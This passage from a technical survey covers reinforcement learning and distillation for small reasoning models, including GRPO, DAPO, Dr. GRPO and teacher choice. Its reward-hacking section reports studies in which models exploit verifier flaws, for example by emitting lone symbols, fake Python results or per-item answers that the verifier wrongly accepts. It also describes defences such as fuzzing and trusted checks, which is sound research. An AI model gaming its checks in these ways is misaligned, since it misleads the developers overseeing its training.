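False positives did more damage. Gupta and Joshi report that when a verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a verifier without faults. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had started to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, instead of the arithmetic it used to do correctly.

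False positives from ordinary unit tests may be less harmful. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks, with either about three tests per task or about 105. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two versions finished only 0.20 points apart on new tasks. The wrong programs that passed had little in common, and the model already wrote such programs before training, so there was no single trick for it to learn. Extending the training from 400 steps to 800 didn't make rewards for wrong programs more common either. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a larger model or a much longer run.

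### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means that a model earns more reward by exploiting a flaw in the verifier, without getting better at the intended task. The "python" flaw was deliberate, but Huang and colleagues encountered reward hacking by accident. They had fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model in their hybrid verifier so that it recognised 62% of the right answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%. They then used it to train the 7-billion-parameter model.

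After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply, but Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as an independent check and found that the model's answers were getting worse. The model had begun to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of meaningless text, and the verifier accepted these as correct. Once a few such answers earn a reward, training makes them more common, which raises the reward further.

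Before fine-tuning, the verifier was less accurate but caused no visible hacking in training. In a separate test, however, it accepted answers made of empty symbols as correct 23.6% of the time. A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will resist hacking in training.

Rule-based verifiers can also be hacked if they check only part of the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that required finding a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models instead listed each train's direction, and they passed because the verifier checked only whether the directions were correct. Helff and colleagues found this shortcut in models trained with a verifier, including GPT-5, but not in models without such training, such as GPT-4o.

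One remedy is a verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, since a misleading answer can steer that reasoning. When Huang and colleagues used one such verifier, the 3-billion-parameter xVerify, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. But this kind of verifier may be worse at hard comparisons. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on 2,500 difficult science and maths answers. The 8-billion-parameter xVerify judged 75.2% correctly. Their own verifier of the same size, which reasons briefly first, judged 86.3% correctly, though they had trained it on similar data.

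Developers can also look for flaws in the verifier before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing, or feeding the verifier many unusual inputs to find wrong answers that it accepts. Developers can then repair the flaws they find, but others may remain. Gupta and Joshi describe how Li and colleagues retrained judge models on known tricks. The retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it, but newly discovered tricks still fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

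Hacking is hard to detect from the reward alone, because the reward goes up whether the model is improving or cheating. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete training record may not be enough to determine how often the model is right, and proposes using trusted checks of some responses to correct the training. The number of checks needed depends on the flaw. In the "python" experiment, the developers had to use a perfect verifier on every second training step to prevent the collapse, and the model still kept producing the word. For instruction following, other researchers have added a second model to check whether a reply does what the user wanted, but *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that this takes extra memory and time.

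### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) contrast these step-level rewards with outcome-level rewards, which come only at the end, in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. In the apple problem, an answer checker gives full reward to the attempt that reaches 9 by squaring 3. A process reward model could penalise the squaring, and could also give credit for the correct steps in a failed attempt.

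DeepSeek nevertheless decided not to use process reward models for R1, its reasoning model. In its 2025 report, DeepSeek explained that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step is correct. Models label steps unreliably, and human labelling is too slow for large-scale training. DeepSeek also expected reward hacking, and retraining the reward model to prevent it would have required more resources and complicated the process.

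Later results support these concerns. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, 43% of the reward gained by training against a process reward model disappeared when the researchers rephrased the solutions, so much of the gain came from wording. Agrawal, Liu and Huang found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a process reward model supplied the reward. Even human labels are unreliable, since about 20% of those in PRM800K, a well-known set of step-by-step judgements, are wrong.

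The best later evidence for process reward models comes from using them more selectively. Agrawal and colleagues also tried a version that uses the process reward model only when every attempt at a problem fails. Otherwise, the answer checker sets the reward. This avoided the hacking and gave GRPO something to learn from on problems where the answer checker alone would give every attempt a 0. Such problems are common for small models. They made up about 35% of the total early in the training that Xu and colleagues studied, even after correcting for the checker's errors.

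## How reinforcement learning updates a small model

The training algorithm turns the verifier's rewards into changes to the model's parameters. The usual algorithm for reasoning is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a 7-billion-parameter maths model.

### One round of training

GRPO repeats the same steps many times:

1. The model writes a group of rollouts for each problem in a batch, often 8 or 16 per problem.
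2. The verifier gives each rollout a reward.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group and computes an advantage, which sets how strongly to raise or lower the probability of that rollout.
4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters, so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely.
5. The updated model writes the next batch of rollouts.

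The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / std

where Rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. Suppose the student writes eight rollouts for the apple problem and two of them reach 9. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failed one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If seven of the eight had been correct, each correct rollout would get only +0.38 and the single failure would get −2.65. The rarer result always has the larger effect per rollout.

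PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older method that GRPO simplifies, compares each reward with a second model's prediction rather than with a group average. The second model is usually about as large as the one being trained, so it takes a lot of memory. It is also hard to train when the only reward comes at the end of a long solution.

### The objective

In each update, GRPO adjusts the parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over the problems in the batch:

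J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ [ min( ρᵢₜAᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − βDᵢₜ ]

- G is the number of rollouts in the group, and Σᵢ adds up the results for all of them.
- Lᵢ is the number of tokens in rollout i, and Σₜ adds up the results for every token position t.
- Aᵢ is the advantage, which is the same for every token in the rollout.
- ρᵢₜ is the probability that the current model gives to the token, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the rollout.
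- The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. A common value of ε is 0.2.
- Dᵢₜ measures how far the model has moved from a fixed earlier copy, called the reference model. It equals q − ln q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. It is 0 when the two agree and 0.19 when the current model's probability is twice the reference model's.
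- β sets how much that movement counts against the model.

The clip keeps one batch of rollouts from changing the model too much. Suppose a token in a correct rollout had a probability of 0.30. Once updates have raised it to 0.36, the ratio is 1.2, and raising it further no longer increases J. If the rollout had failed, lowering the token's probability below 0.24 would not increase J. Because J uses the minimum of the two terms, the limit applies only to changes in the intended direction. If the probability of a token in a correct rollout has fallen by accident, the algorithm can still raise it.

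All the ratios are 1 at the first update after sampling, so the clip matters only when the developer makes several updates from one batch. Settings vary a lot between developers. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, while *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, made 16. In the first stage of training R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) set ε to 10, which removes the lower limit because 1 − 10 is negative and a ratio of probabilities can't be. According to the same paper, a small ε blocks learning from many tokens, and a large one can make training unstable.

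Many later versions drop the reference model, which saves memory and computation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that keeping the trained model close to the reference model matters when the reward comes from a learned model, because learned reward models are accurate only on familiar kinds of text. It argues that a rule-based verifier doesn't have this problem. That is mostly right, although rule-based verifiers also have flaws that a model can learn to exploit.

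### Groups without a signal

A group whose rewards are all equal teaches the model nothing, because every advantage is then zero. Training therefore depends on mixed groups, which contain at least one success and one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Chance of success per attempt | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
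| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 94% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |

Reinforcement learning is harder for weak models mainly because more of their groups of answers are entirely wrong, and a model learns nothing from those groups. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, about 85% of its groups of eight will contain no correct answer, though they take just as much computation to generate. At a 30% success rate, the share falls to about 6%.

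*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates the waste on real problems, using the success rates of Llama 3.1 8B over 64 attempts at each of 215,608 maths problems. On a typical pass, 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17% would give none with groups of 64. Some problems are too hard and others too easy, as the model never solved 4% of them and always solved 7%. The waste also changes during training, because problems stop giving a signal once the model has mastered them.

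When a group contains both correct and failed rollouts, the size of the update depends on how many are correct. Bay and Yearick prove that, leaving aside the clip, the reference model and the division by length, the update from a group of G rollouts with k correct is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. For a group of eight, this factor is 0.33 with one correct rollout, 0.43 with two and 0.50 with four. The update also depends on how the correct rollouts differ from the failed ones.

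A lone success is rare, and it gets a large advantage, +2.65 in a group of eight. If the verifier accepted it by mistake, the update pushes the model strongly towards a wrong solution.

### Getting more mixed groups

Filtering is the most direct remedy. Before training, the developer samples each problem several times and removes those that the model always or never solves. This filter goes out of date as the model changes. DAPO instead filters during training, sampling problems until it has filled the batch with mixed groups. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, this took 3.5 times as many rollouts. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling needn't slow training much, because a few very long rollouts usually determine how long each round takes. Its own run reached the same score sooner with the filter.

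The right difficulty for training problems depends on the model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter base models on easy, medium and hard sets of about 8,000 maths problems each. Mistral 7B did worse as the problems got harder. On the hard set it rarely earned a reward, and its answers grew longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B did best on the hard set and worst on the easy one, most of which it could already solve.

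A curriculum applies this over time, starting with problems the model sometimes solves and adding harder ones as it improves. Training on easy problems alone can also improve a model's accuracy on harder ones. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math only on the school maths problems in GSM8K, and its average accuracy on harder tests nearly doubled. They think this suggests that training reinforced ways of reasoning the model already had, since school maths could hardly have taught it the content of competition problems.

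Larger groups help less than the table suggests, because each one uses more rollouts. Suppose a developer can run 64 rollouts, each with a 2% chance of success. Using them all on one problem gives a 73% chance of one mixed group, while spreading them over eight problems gives 1.2 mixed groups on average. Larger groups make more sense when suitable problems are scarce, or when the developer wants a steadier comparison within each group. Bay and Yearick calculate that, for a problem with a 5% success rate, a group of eight gives on average only 54% of the update that a very large group would give, and that reaching 95% takes a group of 69.

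The remaining option is a better starting model. Raising the success rate from 2% to 30% increases the share of mixed groups from 15% to 94% without extra rollouts. Distillation or further pretraining on maths can do this, and sometimes a better prompt is enough. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. The model's accuracy more than doubled when the prompt included three worked examples, but barely changed when the prompt contained only the question.

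Removing unnecessary format requirements also helps. Zeng and colleagues penalized answers outside the required box. Llama 3.1 8B often got the format wrong, so the penalty fell on many correct solutions. The model's answers grew longer and its training collapsed. Even Qwen2.5-7B, which followed the format from the start, got worse later in training.

### Corrections to GRPO

Liu and colleagues identified two biases in the original objective. One comes from dividing by the length of each rollout. Suppose two failed rollouts each have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. The penalty per token is 0.0058 for the short one and 0.00058 for the long one, so long failures are penalized less per token. Among correct rollouts, the division favours short ones.

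The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves. Bay and Yearick show that, in the limit of very large groups, an improvement on a problem with a 5% success rate counts 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on one with a 50% success rate.

Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead of the length and leaves out the standard deviation. In the apple example, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25. When Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. With Dr. GRPO, wrong answers were much shorter and accuracy held up. Some of the growth in answer length therefore came from GRPO's formula, although developers had often taken it as evidence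 that a model was learning to reason more deeply.

The extra weight on hard problems is less clearly a fault. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of problems reached 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO in the same number of steps. A developer training a weak model might well want that faster progress on hard problems. However, the simulation gave each problem its own parameter, whereas in a language model, learning one problem affects the others.

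The DAPO method combines several changes. *DAPO* added them one at a time in tests on Qwen2.5-32B, which is larger than the models considered here. The scores are averages over 32 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem.

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore rollouts cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + raise the upper clip limit | 38% |
| + penalize very long rollouts gradually | 41% |
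| + give every token in a group equal weight | 42% |
| + use only mixed groups | 50% |

Rollouts that hit the length limit count as failures even if the reasoning was sound, so penalizing them can discourage good reasoning. Ignoring them avoids this problem. The gradual penalty instead starts at 16,384 tokens and grows until the limit of 20,480, which provides a clearer training signal for finishing sooner.

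DAPO raises the upper clip limit from 1.2 to 1.28 to counter a loss of variety in the rollouts. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before clipping stops the increase, while a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. Common choices therefore become dominant, the rollouts for a problem become nearly identical, and mixed groups become rarer. Over ten rounds, the higher limit raises the possible increase in a token's probability from about 6-fold to almost 12-fold. DAPO leaves the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it could push unlikely tokens to zero.

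Giving every token equal weight removes the same length bias that Dr. GRPO addresses. This change added only one point, though *DAPO* reports that it made training more stable. The largest gain came from using only mixed groups, although each gain may depend on the changes made before it.

These corrections may matter little in short runs with small models. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* found that standard GRPO reached 52.6% on GSM8K after 80 steps, while two runs of Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%. The difference between the methods was no larger than the difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs. The length bias probably matters more in long runs, where answers have time to get longer.

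### Runs from base models

DeepSeek's first attempts with smaller models failed. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their answers became more repetitive as they got longer. The method worked when DeepSeek switched to models with 32 to 671 billion parameters, and the company advised other researchers to use models that are large enough.

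But the same report shows that the method can work with 7 billion parameters, given a suitable base model. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model specialised in maths, for about 10,000 updates. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model and 9.3% for GPT-4o. On AIME 2025, it scored 18.1% and the instruction-tuned version 4.6%. DeepSeek chose this model because it came out before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so its pretraining data could not have included solution traces from such models. The report doesn't give the base model's score, so we don't know how much reinforcement learning improved it.

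In the broadest comparison, Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models with GRPO, using the same settings and about 8,000 problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. The table shows the eight small models before and after training.

| Base model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 36.7% → 49.5% | 15.8% → 34.4% | 0.3% → 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 55.7% → 74.4% | 29.6% → 59.0% | 0.1% → 4.2% |
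| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 88.2% → 91.7% | 64.6% → 78.2% | 0.3% → 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 91.6% → 94.4% | 65.4% → 80.2% | 3.4% → 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 65.5% → 90.2% | 63.6% → 80.2% | 8.6% → 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | 28.4% → 78.5% | 19.4% → 39.6% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 39.7% → 79.2% | 13.6% → 23.0% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| Mistral v0.1, 7 billion | 21.2% → 75.0% | 4.2% → 15.8% | 0.0% → 0.2% |

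Every model, including the smallest, improved on the two easier tests. On AIME, only the Qwen models with at least 1.5 billion parameters made noticeable progress. This may help explain DeepSeek's early failures, because DeepSeek used AIME as its main test during development. A model like Llama 3.1 8B would have looked like a complete failure on AIME even though its GSM8K score doubled.

Model family affected the results more than model size. After training, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters scored much higher on MATH-500 than Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Among the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters made little difference after training, while the maths version with 7 billion scored highest on AIME.

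Part of the improvement comes from learning to answer in a usable form. Liu and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 with three prompts. It scored 61.8% when given only the problem, 33.0% with Qwen's own prompt template and 21.2% with the template that DeepSeek used for R1. Across five benchmarks, the model averaged 33.1% with the bare problem and 7.9% with DeepSeek's template before training. After reinforcement learning on a suitable set of problems, it averaged about 40% with any of the three prompts. Measured with DeepSeek's template, the gain is about 32 points, but most of that is accuracy the model had lost because of the template.

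These runs can take fairly little compute. Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and it reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of the 30 problems. The exact figure may be unreliable, since the same base model in experiments by Zeng and colleagues scored 40.0% on a single attempt per problem but 24.0% averaged over 32 attempts.

### Why some families respond better

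*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) argues that some base models already have useful habits that training can strengthen. The experiments used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B both started with low scores. After 250 steps of PPO with four rollouts per problem, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its results and to backtrack (abandon an approach that isn't working), and it did both more often as its score rose. Llama rarely did either before or during training.

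Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that showed these habits, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. When the examples instead contained meaningless placeholder text of the same length, Llama reached about 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone didn't explain the benefit. Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. This suggests that Llama had lacked a way of searching for solutions, and that training with the verifier could later teach it to reach correct ones.

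The habits can also come from pretraining. Llama matched Qwen's progress after further pretraining on mathematical web pages selected to emphasise the same habits. Liu and colleagues separately found that reinforcement learning barely improved the ordinary Llama-3.2-3B on maths, but helped much more after further pretraining on mathematical text.

This fits with how GRPO works, because an update can raise the probability only of behaviours that appear in the model's rollouts. If a model never backtracks, no successful rollout contains backtracking, so training can't reinforce it. But a low starting rate may be enough. Zeng and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Math 7B checked their work or tried several options about three to four times as often after training on maths problems.

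Habits are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Trial and error helps more in Countdown than in most maths, and the main experiment compared only two models. In the SimpleRL-Zoo experiments, Qwen2.5-7B improved with little change in how often it showed these habits. Knowing more maths also raises a model's success rate, and so the share of mixed groups, whether or not the model checks its work.

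### Runs from distilled models

A distilled model starts with both advantages. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 examples generated with R1. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, while the ordinary Qwen2.5 base model of the same size scored 0.1%. If the success rate were 28.9% on every problem, 93% of groups of eight would be mixed, compared with less than 1% at a rate of 0.1%. The real difference is smaller, because the distilled model almost always solves some problems and almost never solves others. DeepSeek left it to other researchers to apply reinforcement learning to its distilled models.

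In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, Dang and Ngo (2025) used a very small compute budget of 24 hours on four A40 GPUs, which limited them to six rollouts per problem and about 4,000 tokens per rollout. Their first run, Open-RS1, used 18,615 fairly hard maths problems. Open-RS2 used 7,000 problems of mixed difficulty, and Open-RS3 used the same 7,000 but gave shorter correct answers a higher reward. The table compares these runs with two larger efforts, Still-3 and DeepScaleR, that started from the same distilled model. AMC 2023 is an easier competition than AIME.

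| Run | AIME 2024, start → finish | AMC 2023, start → finish | Training length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 28.8% → 30.0% | 62.9% → 70.0% | 100 steps | about $42 |
| Open-RS2 | 28.8% → 30.0% | 62.9% → 80.0% | 50 steps | about $42 |
| Open-RS3 | 28.8% → 46.7% | 62.9% → 72.5% | 50 steps | about $42 |
| Still-3 | 28.8% → 32.5% | 62.9% → 66.7% | – | thousands of dollars |
| DeepScaleR | 28.8% → 43.1% | 62.9% → 73.6% | – | thousands of dollars |

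The best-known result, Open-RS3's 46.7%, is higher than the 44.6% of OpenAI's o1-preview, but it is probably partly luck. Open-RS3 solved 14 of the 30 problems, while the other two Open-RS models solved nine each. Open-RS2 trained for just as long on the same problems and did better than Open-RS3 on all four of the other benchmarks. Across all five benchmarks, the three models averaged 53.0%, 55.7% and 56.3%, close to DeepScaleR's 57.0% and above the starting model's 48.9%.

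Even that average gain is uncertain, because Dang and Ngo measured their own models but took the starting model's scores from earlier reports. All three of their models scored 8 to 9 points higher than the starting model on the OlympiadBench problem set, although they were trained in different ways. A difference in how the models were tested could also produce such similar gains.

Training can go wrong quickly in these runs. Open-RS1 improved for 50 to 100 steps, but after 200 steps its accuracy on AMC 2023 had fallen below 60%, lower than before training. Its answers also became longer again and included unreadable text and languages other than English. Mixing in easier problems gave a larger early gain, but accuracy still fell after 150 to 200 steps. Rewarding short answers controlled their length but did not stop the model from mixing languages.

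Dang and Ngo mostly blame the token limit. The distilled model had learned to write long solutions, and it often hit the limit before giving an answer. The verifier then gives a 0 even if the reasoning was sound. DAPO avoids this error by ignoring rollouts that hit the limit. The problem is hard to fix on a small budget because longer rollouts take more memory and time.

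## Distillation on a teacher's written solutions

In off-policy distillation, the student imitates the teacher's written solutions, so it can learn even from problems it never solves on its own. But the developer needs a teacher that can solve them.

### The procedure and the loss

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, describe the usual procedure:

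1. The developer chooses problems with known answers.
2. The teacher writes one or more solution traces for each problem.
3. A verifier compares each final answer with the known one, and the developer discards the traces that fail.
4. The developer fine-tunes the student on the remaining traces.

The filter checks only the final answer, so it can keep traces with faulty reasoning. Filtering also makes the training set easier. If the teacher solves 95% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones, the share of hard problems falls from half to 17%. Sampling the teacher more often on hard problems can restore the balance.

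The student's loss on one trace is the cross-entropy, added up over the tokens:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's trace, and p is the probability the student gives that token after reading the problem and the teacher's earlier tokens. Suppose the teacher wrote "23 − 20" and the student gave these three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.95. With natural logarithms, their losses are 0.11, 1.20 and 0.05, so most of the loss comes from the minus sign.

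An older form of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's full probability distribution over the next token. At each position, the loss is −Σᵥ q(v) log p(v), where v runs over the vocabulary and q(v) and p(v) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token v. If the teacher gives 0.8 to the minus sign and 0.2 to the word "minus", the student learns from both probabilities at once. A written trace contains only one of the two tokens at that position, so the student would need many traces to learn the same probabilities.

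Most developers use written traces anyway, because they are easier to get. Companies with closed models often don't release token probabilities, and models from different families usually split text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to compare. Written traces can also be unavailable. Users of several closed models see only a summary of the reasoning, which limits the choice of teacher.

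Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) described distillation as training a student to match the teacher's full output probabilities, and Kim and Rush (2016) applied it to whole sequences written by the teacher. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) and Magister and colleagues (2022) then fine-tuned small models on the reasoning steps of large ones, at a time when chain-of-thought prompting helped only very large models. Hsieh and colleagues (2023) reported that such students could outperform larger models with less training data. Fu and colleagues (2023) trained students to match the teacher's probabilities where the two models' tokens lined up, and used the teacher's written text where they did not. This early work mostly taught students particular tasks. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), the main approach is now to train on the long traces of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

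### The DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek fine-tuned six students on the same 804,745 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning examples, mostly in maths and programming, and about 200,000 covered other tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reasoning traces came from a partly trained version of the model. DeepSeek sampled several traces per problem, kept only the correct ones, and removed any that mixed languages or were hard to read.

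The maths examples averaged about 6,100 tokens and the programming examples about 7,400, and the whole set came to roughly 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained each student on the full set two or three times, and left out reinforcement learning to show what distillation could do by itself. With the teacher already trained, creating the data took 5,000 GPU hours by DeepSeek's count, compared with 147,000 for the whole R1 project.

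| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Student, Qwen 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, Llama 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Student, Qwen 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, Qwen 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, Llama 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
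| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but solved about half as many of the programming problems. On GPQA-Diamond, it was 16 points behind GPT-4o and 9 points above random guessing. One likely reason the student did better at maths is that DeepSeek started the two smallest students from versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in maths. Science questions also require factual knowledge, which small models store less of, and only about 1% of the examples were about science. Programming made up 26% of the data, so a shortage of examples can't explain the programming score.

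The result for Llama 3.1 8B is perhaps the most striking. In the SimpleRL-Zoo experiments, this base model stayed at 0.2% on AIME after reinforcement learning, and as a student of R1 it reached 50.4%. The comparison isn't fair to reinforcement learning, because those experiments used only about 8,000 problems. (DeepSeek's own comparison, at 32 billion parameters, also favoured distillation.)

### Which teacher to use

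A teacher's own score is a poor predictor of how well its students will do. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 reasoning models write solutions to the same 5,000 maths problems, then fine-tuned five base models on each teacher's solutions. They repeated the process three times. The table shows six of the teachers, ordered by their own scores. Scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500.

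| Teacher | Own score | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3% | 77.2% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1% | 77.1% | 28.1% | 47.3% | 55.8% | 29.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3% | 66.7% | 15.2% | 40.7% | 47.9% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3% | 76.8% | 28.2% | 51.8% | 61.9% | 33.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2% | 77.4% | 27.1% | 52.0% | 61.2% | 33.0% |
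| Qwen3-8B | 82.5% | 74.6% | 26.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% | 34.2% |

Every student's best teacher was among the three with the lowest scores in this table. A 4-billion-parameter teacher did almost as well as R1 with the 14-billion-parameter student and better with the other four, though only by 0.1 points with Llama. But a low score did not guarantee a good teacher, since Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which scored 72.7%, produced the worst version of every student.

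Yang and colleagues suggest that a good trace contains something new to the student but still resembles text the student might write. They score a trace by dividing the sum of its tokens' ranks by the sum of their surprisals, and a lower ratio is better. A token's rank is its position in the student's list of likely next tokens, and its surprisal is −log p, the same quantity as the loss. A token with probability 0.1 that ranks second has a ratio of 2/2.30, or 0.87. The ratio is 9.5 for an obvious token with probability 0.9 and rank 1, which offers little to learn, and about 33 for a token with probability 0.0001 and rank 300, which is far from anything the student would write.

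This ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' final scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Surprisal alone predicted the scores less well. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 47.6% after training on traces from the teacher Magistral-Small, which had an average surprisal of 0.55. It scored 52.0% with traces from Qwen3-8B, whose average surprisal was 0.65, but only 42.7% with those from GPT-OSS-20B, at 1.36.

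*Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) nevertheless selects text that is familiar to the student. While the teacher is writing, the method repeatedly chooses the candidate continuation to which the student assigns a higher probability, and the developer keeps the traces that end in a correct answer. This needn't contradict the results of Yang and colleagues, who mainly compared different teachers. Even the most familiar of several continuations from one strong teacher may contain plenty that is new to the student.

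### Long traces and very small students

The length of the traces matters too. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama models on solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH. One experiment compared long traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview with short ones from the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Another compared a 72-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives average scores on five maths benchmarks for the eight small students.

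| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 59.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.8% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 18.5% |
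| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32.5% | 33.1% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.2% | 31.5% | 25.6% | 25.1% |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and larger ones did better with long traces. The evidence on teacher size is weaker. The small teacher was better only for the three students with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and for one of them by less than a point.

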